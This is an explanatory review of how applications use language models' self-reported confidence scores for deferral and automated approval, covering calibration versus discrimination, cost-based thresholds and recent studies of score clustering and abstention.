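# Relying on a language model's own confidence in decision support and safety-critical work

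## What a model's stated confidence is and how applications use it

A language model's stated confidence is the number or phrase it outputs to describe how likely its answer is to be right. Many applications request it with every answer and use it to advise a person, to pick cases for review or to let an action go ahead. For example, a hospital might normally have two doctors read each scan. A model suggests a diagnosis to the first doctor and adds "95% confident". The hospital's software closes any case that scores above a threshold of 90%, so the second doctor never reads the scan. This rule may be reasonable if diagnoses with scores that high are wrong one time in twenty and the hospital can accept that rate. But if the model gives nearly every diagnosis a score of 95%, almost no scan gets a second reading.

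### Where the score comes from and what it looks like

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. It generates the confidence figure "95" the same way it generates the diagnosis, and no separate component measures how reliable the answer is. Podolak and Verma (2025) note in *Read Your Own Mind* that researchers have not agreed on what the number represents. They also cite earlier work showing that a model asked the same question twice may give one answer at 100% confidence and a different answer at 95%, figures that cannot both be right.

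An application can ask for the model's confidence in the same prompt as the question. One prompt tested in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reads: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." The application can also ask in a second turn, or in a fresh session that contains only the question and the proposed answer.

Most applications ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use few of these values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies. Other applications ask for a labelled class. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models choose from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase into a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the share of answers that had been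 correct when the model chose that phrase. The two probabilities can differ a good deal because a model may not use "likely" the way people do.

Hedging words are a looser form of stated confidence because they are part of the answer and apply to individual claims. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), a reply states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, but hedges his birth year with "I think" and "I'm not sure". The reply expresses two levels of confidence, so software that uses a single score needs a rule for choosing which claim matters.

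The simplest form of stated confidence is a choice between keeping an answer and withdrawing it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, showed models their own earlier answers and had them either commit the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Across four models and two question sets, the share of answers withdrawn ranged from 6% to 83%. When an application uses this choice instead of a numerical confidence, the model's behaviour sets the threshold for withdrawing an answer, rather than the application's builder, and that threshold can be almost anywhere.

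### Numbers that look like stated confidence

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer while producing them. It never appears in the text, and some providers do not release it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain that it can mislead because it applies to the wording of a claim. If a true claim has fifty natural phrasings, each may have a low probability. A false claim can also have a high probability, as in Xiong and colleagues' example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word follows easily from the last.

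One way to measure a model's confidence in a claim as a whole is to show it its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the option "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this measure P(True). It is still a token probability.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. Podolak and Verma illustrate it with Charles Babbage's birthplace. A single reply gives Cambridge with 80% confidence. Of seven repeated replies, five give Cambridge and two give London, an agreement of 71%. Babbage was most probably born in London, so both scores are high for an answer that is probably wrong.

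A forecast about a patient is different from a model's stated confidence. If a model answers "30% risk of stroke", the 30% is part of the answer. Stated confidence would be a second figure, for how likely 30% is to be the right estimate for this patient. Testing the forecast means following many such patients to see how many have strokes, whereas testing stated confidence means marking answers right or wrong. Software that confuses the two figures will treat a correct estimate of 3% for a healthy patient as an answer in which the model has almost no confidence.

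### Calibration, discrimination and a graded signal

A score is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right at that score, so 80% of the answers scored 80 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. A score can have either property without the other. In a hypothetical example, three systems each score the same ten answers, of which eight are right and two are wrong.

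| Answer | Outcome | Constant score | Inflated score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | right | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | right | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 | right | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| 5 | right | 80 | 97 | 75 |
| 6 | right | 80 | 97 | 75 |
| 7 | right | 80 | 96 | 75 |
| 8 | right | 80 | 94 | 50 |
| 9 | wrong | 80 | 95 | 75 |
| 10 | wrong | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.163 | 0 |
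| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n_b* is the number in group *b*. All the inflated scores lie between 90 and 99, so they fall into one group when groups are ten points wide. Their average is 96.3 and accuracy is 80, which gives an ECE of 0.163. Splitting that group just above 95 would raise the ECE to 0.195. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten groups, while Tian and colleagues describe averaging squared gaps, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

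The AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. The inflated score ranks the right answer higher in 15 of them, so its AUROC is 0.94. The constant score ties in all 16, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A threshold just below 80 accepts every answer, including both wrong ones, and any higher threshold accepts none. The inflated score is misleading at face value because one would expect a threshold of 89 to let through about one wrong answer in ten, but it lets through two. However, a threshold of 95 accepts seven answers, all of them right. Someone who has checked enough answers can correct an inflated score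 by moving the threshold or rescaling the numbers. Neither method works on a constant score, because all the answers stay tied.

The last column is a small example of a graded signal, a score with many possible values where a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right. Half of the answers scored 50 are right, as are three quarters of those scored 75 and all of those scored 100. A real graded signal would have far more than three levels.

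Both faults appear in real tests. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems, gave 100% confidence on every one. It got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064, but the score could not separate its errors from its correct answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, collected 10,705 answers from a small open model, about four in five of them right. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57 and it took eight distinct values. No threshold on it produced a set of accepted answers that was 90% accurate. A separate scorer that they trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88, and it could accept 85.5% of all answers at 90% accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two by ECE would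 have picked the stated confidence, which was useless for this purpose. The model has only two billion parameters, so these figures should not be applied to a large commercial model.

### Three uses and what each assumes

In the mildest use, the application shows the score beside the answer and a person decides. This assumes that the score is about right, since a doctor who sees "95%" has no way to convert it into the actual chance that the answer is correct. It also assumes that the person reads the words as the builder intended. Wording strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a test in which participants never relied on answers that began "I am not confident, maybe it's", but relied on 64% of those beginning "I believe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". If the model uses the confident phrase more often than its accuracy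 justifies, people will still rely on those answers.

Deferral means passing a case to a person or another system instead of acting on the model's answer. For this use, what matters most is how well confidence ranks the cases. If reviewers have time for 40 cases, they need the 40 most doubtful ones, whether those score 30 or 93. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes this arrangement for data taken from clinical-trial documents. Human reviewers checked the 40 items with the lowest model confidence and confirmed the model's decision on 35. They also checked 24 items drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. All five disagreements were in the low-confidence group, as one would hope, but the sample is small. If they had fallen at random among the 64 items, all five would still have been in that group about 9% of the time.

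The most demanding use of a confidence score is to permit automatic action. Answers above the threshold take effect without review, so every confident error (a wrong answer whose score is above the threshold in use) goes through. This use assumes that errors are rare among the highest-scored answers and will stay rare on future cases. A good AUROC does not guarantee this, because it averages over all pairs of answers. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, token probability had an AUROC of 0.80. A threshold on it allowed 71.8% of answers to be accepted at 90% accuracy, but only 15.4% at 95% accuracy.

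A rule that defers uncertain cases to a person is often also a rule that lets the software act automatically on the rest. A designer may present the hospital's software as sending uncertain scans to a second reader. But all the other scans then get no second reader, and the safety case has to be based on those scans.

Descriptions of such systems also use "confidence" for scores that the language model never stated. *RadAnnotate* (2026) describes a system for labelling radiology reports that accepted 140 of 255 reports without manual work and cut annotation time from 510 minutes to 230. Its confidence scores came from classifiers trained for each type of finding. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients' treatment histories into successive courses of therapy. It bases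 confidence in a model's decision on how clinicians have ruled on comparable changes of treatment. Good results with such scores are not evidence that asking a model how sure it is would also work.

### Early findings, 2022 and 2023

Lin, Hilton and Evans reported what they believe was the first demonstration that a model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with the model's answer and a percentage reflecting how often the model got that type of question right. They then tested it on unfamiliar questions. When questions had several correct answers, the stated percentages missed the true accuracy by 16.4 points on average, compared with 33.7 for token probability. On multiplication and division, token probability was more accurate, missing by 9.4 points compared with 19.0 for the stated percentages.

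Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", whose title people often cite as proof that they do. Its evidence is about token probabilities. Their largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, was useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, but it needed some worked examples in the prompt to be well calibrated. The team also tried training the model to write out the percentage chance that it could answer a question. Early experiments showed no major gain, and they continued with a numerical output added to the network instead.

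In 2023 researchers turned to chat models, which companies had trained further on human ratings. Tian and colleagues found that asking these models to state a probability often halved the ECE compared with using the models' own probabilities. The models' makers mostly withheld token probabilities, so the comparison instead used how often ten repeated answers agreed. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.078 with this measure and 0.024 with stated probabilities. On questions built around popular misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence still had an ECE of 0.350.

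Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic. Over eight question sets, mostly tests of reasoning, stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and was well above accuracy. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. The two 2023 papers conflict less than they seem to, because Tian and colleagues showed that stated confidence could be better calibrated than the alternatives, while Xiong and colleagues showed that it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

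Those models are now several generations old, and the level of the scores has improved in at least some of their successors. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported markedly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Reasoning before answering can also improve ranking. Podolak and Verma raised the AUROC of one DeepSeek model's stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80 by letting it generate up to 500 tokens of reasoning first. There is less evidence of progress without such reasoning. Kumaran (2026) tested four models without it, including Gemma 4, and found that the AUROC of their numerical scores was between 0.51 and 0.68, about the same as GPT-4's in 2023.

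## What a decision requires of a confidence score

The hospital in the earlier example closed any case that scored above 90%. Whether 90% is the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do and how much time and money a second reading takes, not on the model. The threshold the builder works out from these determines which faults in the score do damage.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

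Suppose that a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and giving no answer gains and loses nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worthwhile on average when

$$p - (1-p)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When λ is 1, an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 90% at λ = 9, 95% at λ = 19, and 99% at λ = 99. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% therefore means treating a wrong answer as about five times as bad.

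In many applications the alternative to accepting an answer is to have someone check it. Let a review cost *r* and a missed error cost *e*, and assume that review catches every error. Accepting an answer unreviewed then costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average, so accepting is cheaper only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

This is the same rule in different units. Accepting a right answer saves *r* and accepting a wrong one loses *e* − *r*, so λ is (*e* − *r*)/*r*. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, λ is 19 and both formulas give 95%. If reviewers catch only a fraction *s* of errors, review is worth less and the threshold drops to 1 − *r*/(*se*). With the same costs, if reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold drops from 95% to 93.75%.

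*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) cites Chow's 1970 rule, which accepts a label only if its probability exceeds 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for declining to choose. *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar model in medicine, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

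Medical researchers also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harms it implies. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that treating at a 5% risk implies that untreated disease is 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. This calculation is a good check on any threshold that someone chose because it was a round number. The hospital's 90% threshold implies that a missed error is only ten times as bad as having to do a second reading. If the true ratio is a thousand, the threshold should be 99.9%.

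All these formulas use the actual chance that an answer is right, but an application has only a score to use instead. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain significant error. How poorly it performs depends on where the error occurs.

### A thousand answers and three scores

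Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Each review counts as a loss of 1, each missed error counts as a loss of 20, and the software accepts any answer with a score of 95 or higher.

The first score is "95" for every answer. The second, a graded score, sorts the answers into three groups and labels each with its actual accuracy: 99% for 600 answers, 90% for 300 and 36% for 100. The third, a coarse score, marks 700 answers "95", although only 93% of them are right, and gives a lower mark to the other 300, of which 51 are wrong.

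| Method | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Answers reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant score | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Graded score | 600 | 6 | 400 | 520 |
| Coarse score | 700 | 49 | 300 | 1,280 |

Using the graded score nearly halves the cost compared with reviewing everything, while the coarse score raises it, even though the coarse score is informative. Answers in its upper group are right 93% of the time, compared with 83% in its lower group, and its AUROC is about 0.62.

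The saving compared with reviewing every answer depends only on the number of answers the software accepts (*n*), the share of those that are right (*a*), and the threshold (*t*).

$$\text{saving} = n \cdot e \cdot (a - t)$$

This is 600 × 20 × 0.04 = 480 for the graded score and 700 × 20 × (−0.02) = −280 for the coarse score. The coarse score's loss is more than a quarter of the review budget, because the 700 answers fall two percentage points on the wrong side of the threshold.

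In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) proves the general result for models that predict patients' risks. Acting on a model's predictions beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. It beats treating everybody only if the rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold. Applied to reviewing a model's answers, the first test requires the accepted answers to be right more often than the threshold, and the second requires the rest to be right less often. The coarse score fails the first test but passes the second, which is why it does better than accepting everything.

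The size of the error in a score matters much less than how close it is to the decision threshold. With a threshold of 90% and a missed error counted as 10, the same coarse score would be useful, reducing the total from 1,000 to 790. Suppose the graded score labelled its worst group "60" when only 36% of those answers are right. Despite the 24-point gap, the software would still review all of them and the total would still be 520. Yet this mislabelled graded score has a worse ECE (0.024) than the coarse score does when its lower group carries the correct label of 83 (0.014). *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise observes that the value of clinical risk models is most sensitive to miscalibration close to the treatment threshold.

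### What calibration buys

Suppose someone checks the coarse score and relabels its upper group from "95" to "93". No answer now reaches the threshold, so a person reviews every answer and the cost is 1,000. Relabelling removes the loss of 280 but saves no review work.

Decision theorists call that loss swap regret. It measures how much better a decision-maker would have done by consistently swapping one action for another at a given score, here "review" for "accept" at 95. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the gain from calibrating the score. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) gives the related result that a score is calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on it alone has any swap regret, however they value the possible outcomes. This is the best argument for calibration, since it protects users whose priorities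 the builder does not know. But calibration alone saves no work. To save work, users need a group of answers whose accuracy is above the threshold for acceptance, and a score can pick out such a group only by discriminating between right and wrong answers.

A score can beat both simple policies and still not be good enough. If the graded score labelled its middle group "96" instead of "90", the software would accept 900 answers, 36 of them wrong, at a total cost of 820. That is less than the cost of reviewing everything, but 300 more than the cost with correct labels. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues count this kind of miscalibration in medical risk scores as clinically harmful, although a narrower definition, also in use, covers only scores that do worse than treating everyone or no one.

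A builder who does not yet know how harmful errors will be can average over many levels of harm. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) computes the score for answering whenever stated confidence *s* reaches a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer scores *s* and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*). A wrong answer therefore scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, while abstaining always scores zero.

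Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, and all of them scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because more of Llama's wrong answers had a stated confidence close to 100%. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence scores on separate questions, its ECE fell to 0.015 and its payoff rose to 0.02, about the same as never answering. The recalibrated scores were well calibrated but close to useless, since Llama got only 19% of the questions right and the scores did not separate those answers well enough from the wrong ones. The payoff measure gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that no application would use, so anyone who knows how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer in their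 own application would do better to calculate the payoff from that.

### How few thresholds a coarse score offers

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. A score with two values gives one way to accept some answers and reject the rest, and a score with three values gives two. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, call each achievable pair of coverage (the share of answers accepted) and error rate among accepted answers an operating point. Apart from accepting everything or nothing, the coarse score has only one operating point, at 70% coverage and 7% error, and setting the threshold to 96 or 98 does not create another.

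This matters most when costs are uncertain or change. The coarse score's single cut is better than both simple policies only if a missed error costs about 6 to 14 times as much as a review. With the graded score, at least one of the two cuts is better than both policies for any ratio from about 1.6 to 100.

Finer labels might also separate good answers from a bad group. The 700 answers marked "95" could consist of 600 of which 99% are right and 100 of which 57% are right. Accepting only the 600 would reduce the cost to 520, the same as with the graded score, but no threshold can separate them while all 700 share a label.

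Training a model to report its confidence does not necessarily make it use more distinct scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained with another group's method for reporting confidence and found that every score had a single decimal place, although the prompt set no such limit. With such scores, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 accept the same answers, those scored 1.0.

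Sun et al. note that operators usually start from an error budget, such as 5%, and look for the highest coverage within it. This rule differs from a 95% threshold and can give a worse result. In the example, accepting the graded score's top two groups gives 900 answers with 36 errors, a 4% error rate that is within budget. But the middle group is only 90% right, so each of its answers costs 2 on average to accept and 1 to review. Whether accepting the middle group raises costs depends on that group's own accuracy, but the budget limits only the average error among all accepted answers, which the very accurate top group keeps low.

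### Who should apply the threshold

An application can compare the score with the threshold in its own code, or it can state the penalties in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the second arrangement in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a framework they call RiskEval. They told the model it would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get 0 for "ABSTAIN", and they also asked it for a numerical confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, so the ideal threshold ran from 9% to 99%, but they did not give the model the threshold.

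The experiment covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The models' rate of abstention hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but that is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The models failed to turn their confidence into a suitable decision about whether to answer. Instructing them to use their stated confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

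Wang and colleagues measured this failure in several ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match what the model's stated confidence would require. Regret, as they define it, is the distance between stated confidence and the threshold when the decision doesn't match. Both measures use the stated confidence whether or not it is accurate, so an overconfident model can score well on them. Qwen3-Next-Think had a regret of only 0.025 on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above, but still lost heavily. Normalised utility does count actual losses. It is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, which equals the share of questions answered multiplied by the gap between accuracy on those questions and the threshold. The same gap determined the result in the thousand-answer example.

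They then enforced the threshold from outside, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence was at least λ/(1+λ). These are the normalised utilities for four of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Mean stated confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam, model decides | Humanity's Last Exam, threshold enforced | GPQA Diamond, model decides | GPQA Diamond, threshold enforced |
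|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

Enforcement helped all ten models on both of these question sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, all ten still scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers.

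The reason is that the scores were far too high where it mattered. Gemini 3 Flash had a mean stated confidence of 0.888 and an ECE of 0.499, which points to an accuracy of roughly 40%. Penalties of 10 and above require an accuracy of at least 91%. The model's policy consistency was 0.403, so if it almost never abstained, about 40% of its answers cleared the threshold. A loss of 0.169 over all questions implies that around half of those answers were right. Letting software make the decision instead of the model cannot correct a score that is about 40 points too high.

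GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence was lower, so few of its answers reached the threshold. On GPQA Diamond, several models also reached zero mainly by abstaining. The positive scores there were small, but even a model that was always right could score no more than 0.09 at a penalty of 10. Enforcing the threshold can also slightly lower utility when a model is underconfident. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was well below its accuracy, and enforcement lowered its utility from 0.005 to 0.002.

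How well an outside threshold works therefore depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which varies widely between models. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), keeping only the 30% of answers with the highest confidence raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 92.7% to 98.7% and GPT-5.4's from 92.4% to 96.8%. It made no useful difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, and a stricter threshold would have made that system more dangerous, since only 11.3% of its most confident tenth of answers were correct.

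Models respond to some instructions about when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) stated the confidence threshold for answering as a percentage, so models did not have to work it out from penalties. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, and was right more often when it did answer. But it did not apply the threshold as written. When the instructed threshold was about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer on questions where its confidence (measured as a recalibrated token probability) was 80%. The same prompt had so little effect on Gemma 3 that the researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

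Rewarding abstention has more effect than punishing errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. When they raised the penalty to 100, the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40, that share fell to 28.5%. With that reward, "I don't know" always scored more than even a right answer, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The announced payoffs changed the model's behaviour, but they didn't set a threshold that anyone could have calculated in advance.

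It may be possible to train a model to abstain more when errors carry a higher penalty. An earlier attempt put a target accuracy *p* in the prompt and penalised errors by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the threshold formula solved for λ, but the model did not adjust to the target. He et al. traced the failure to the training method, which generates several responses to each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division gives the same result for a penalty of 9 as for a penalty of 1. After they removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, a model with four billion parameters learned to abstain more as the target rose, from 19% of questions at a target of 10% to 49% at a target of 90%.

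At the 90% target, though, only about 81% of its answers were right on average over eight question sets. A larger model came much closer when the researchers pooled all the questions, but its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still fell short of the target by 37 points on average. So whoever sets the target in the prompt still has to measure the resulting accuracy, as they would for a threshold in code.

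## Asking for the score: scales, wording and rounding

The scores a threshold relies on depend partly on how the application asks for them. The builder chooses the scale, the wording of the request, and whether the model gives its score before or after the answer. Each choice can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

### Which numbers come back

Dai and Wang tested the effect of the scale on six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The prompt asked for an answer and then a whole-number confidence score, from "no confidence at all" at the bottom of the scale to "absolute certainty" at the top.

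On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and three values made up most of each model's replies. One value dominated for every model, and answers with that score were right less often than the score implied.

| Model | Commonest score | Answers with that score | Right among those | AUROC of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.88 |
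| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.74 |

The AUROCs in the last column are the best evidence in favour of these scores. They range from 0.74 to 0.88, which means the scores ranked the answers usefully even with only a handful of distinct values. But the figures for the two models whose most common score is 100 are inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those it scored 100, so it must have been right on about 76% of the rest. Scores that separate answers so weakly could not produce an AUROC much above 0.6. Qwen3-30B's figures have a similar but smaller mismatch. The evidence of useful ranking is therefore stronger for the other four models.

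Scores still cluster in newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. Every answer had to come with a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results when the folder also contained irrelevant documents:

| Model | Answers scored 90–100 | Right among those | Right among the rest |
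|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 of 123 | 81% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 of 114 | 80% | 1 of 11 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 101 of 123 | 78% | 12 of 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 of 122 | 92% | 21 of 37 |
| Fable 5 | 81 of 118 | 89% | 23 of 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 of 123 | 93% | 20 of 47 |

All six models were right more often when they scored an answer 90 or above than when they scored it lower. This is of little use with GPT-5.6-sol, which scored almost every answer that high. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it scored all 123 answers at 90 or above and got 83% of them right. Qwen3.8-Max scored 47 answers below 90, including 27 of its 32 errors. The samples are small. The true accuracies are probably somewhat higher, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers for their format.

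*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested an even newer model, GPT-6-sol, by asking it to judge whether texts contained false or unsupported content and to state a probability for each verdict. It was also overconfident, more so than most of the cheaper "decision models" in the test, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts instead of generating text.

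Some models do spread their scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range, and the answers it scored higher were right more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored nearly all its answers either at about 25 or between 80 and 100. The prompt may have helped create the lower cluster, since it gave 25 as the right score for a random guess among four options.

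### Changing the numerical scale

Dai and Wang repeated their test with scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50, adding a seventh, smaller model. They compared the scales by metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to the model's ability at the task. A value of 1 means the confidence scores lose none of the available information. The average was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100.

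Every model did better with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale, but the gain was modest. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05. On the academic questions, raising the randomness of the models' output did not change the gain in efficiency, and rewording the prompt did not change GPT-5.2's gain.

The shorter scale also spread out the scores, which may matter more to someone setting a threshold. On the academic questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's scores (a measure of how evenly it used the different values) rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven.

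Raising the bottom of the scale did not spread out the scores. A range of 20–100 made little difference. With 60–100, the models kept giving numbers near the top, and efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. Part of this drop may come from the calculation. Dai and Wang converted every score to its position on the scale and then split the scores at 90% and 95% of the way up. A reply of "95" is 95% of the way up a 0–100 scale but only 87.5% of the way up a 60–100 scale, so at the 90% split the same reply would move from the confident group to the unconfident one.

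Unusual ranges didn't eliminate rounding either. On a scale of 0–73, GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 77% of the time, compared with 94% on 0–100. On a scale of 3–38, 9% to 21% of replies were clearly out of range, depending on the model. An application using such a scale would have to reject or repair those replies.

A model may use even fewer values on a very short scale. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. On a 0–100 scale, the model used eight values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95. On a 0–9 scale, it used only seven, and most scores were 8 or 9. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence for it comes from one study of short questions with clear answers.

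### Numbers, labels and the option to pass

Labels such as "fairly confident" avoid false precision, but software still has to turn them into numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces its labels, from "very low" to "very high", at equal intervals. That spacing is the researcher's assumption about what the labels mean. Kumaran and colleagues instead offered ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and assigned each a probability range of ten percentage points.

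A model's stated confidence in one format may not predict its confidence in another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They decided in advance that a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between formats would show that all three measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass.

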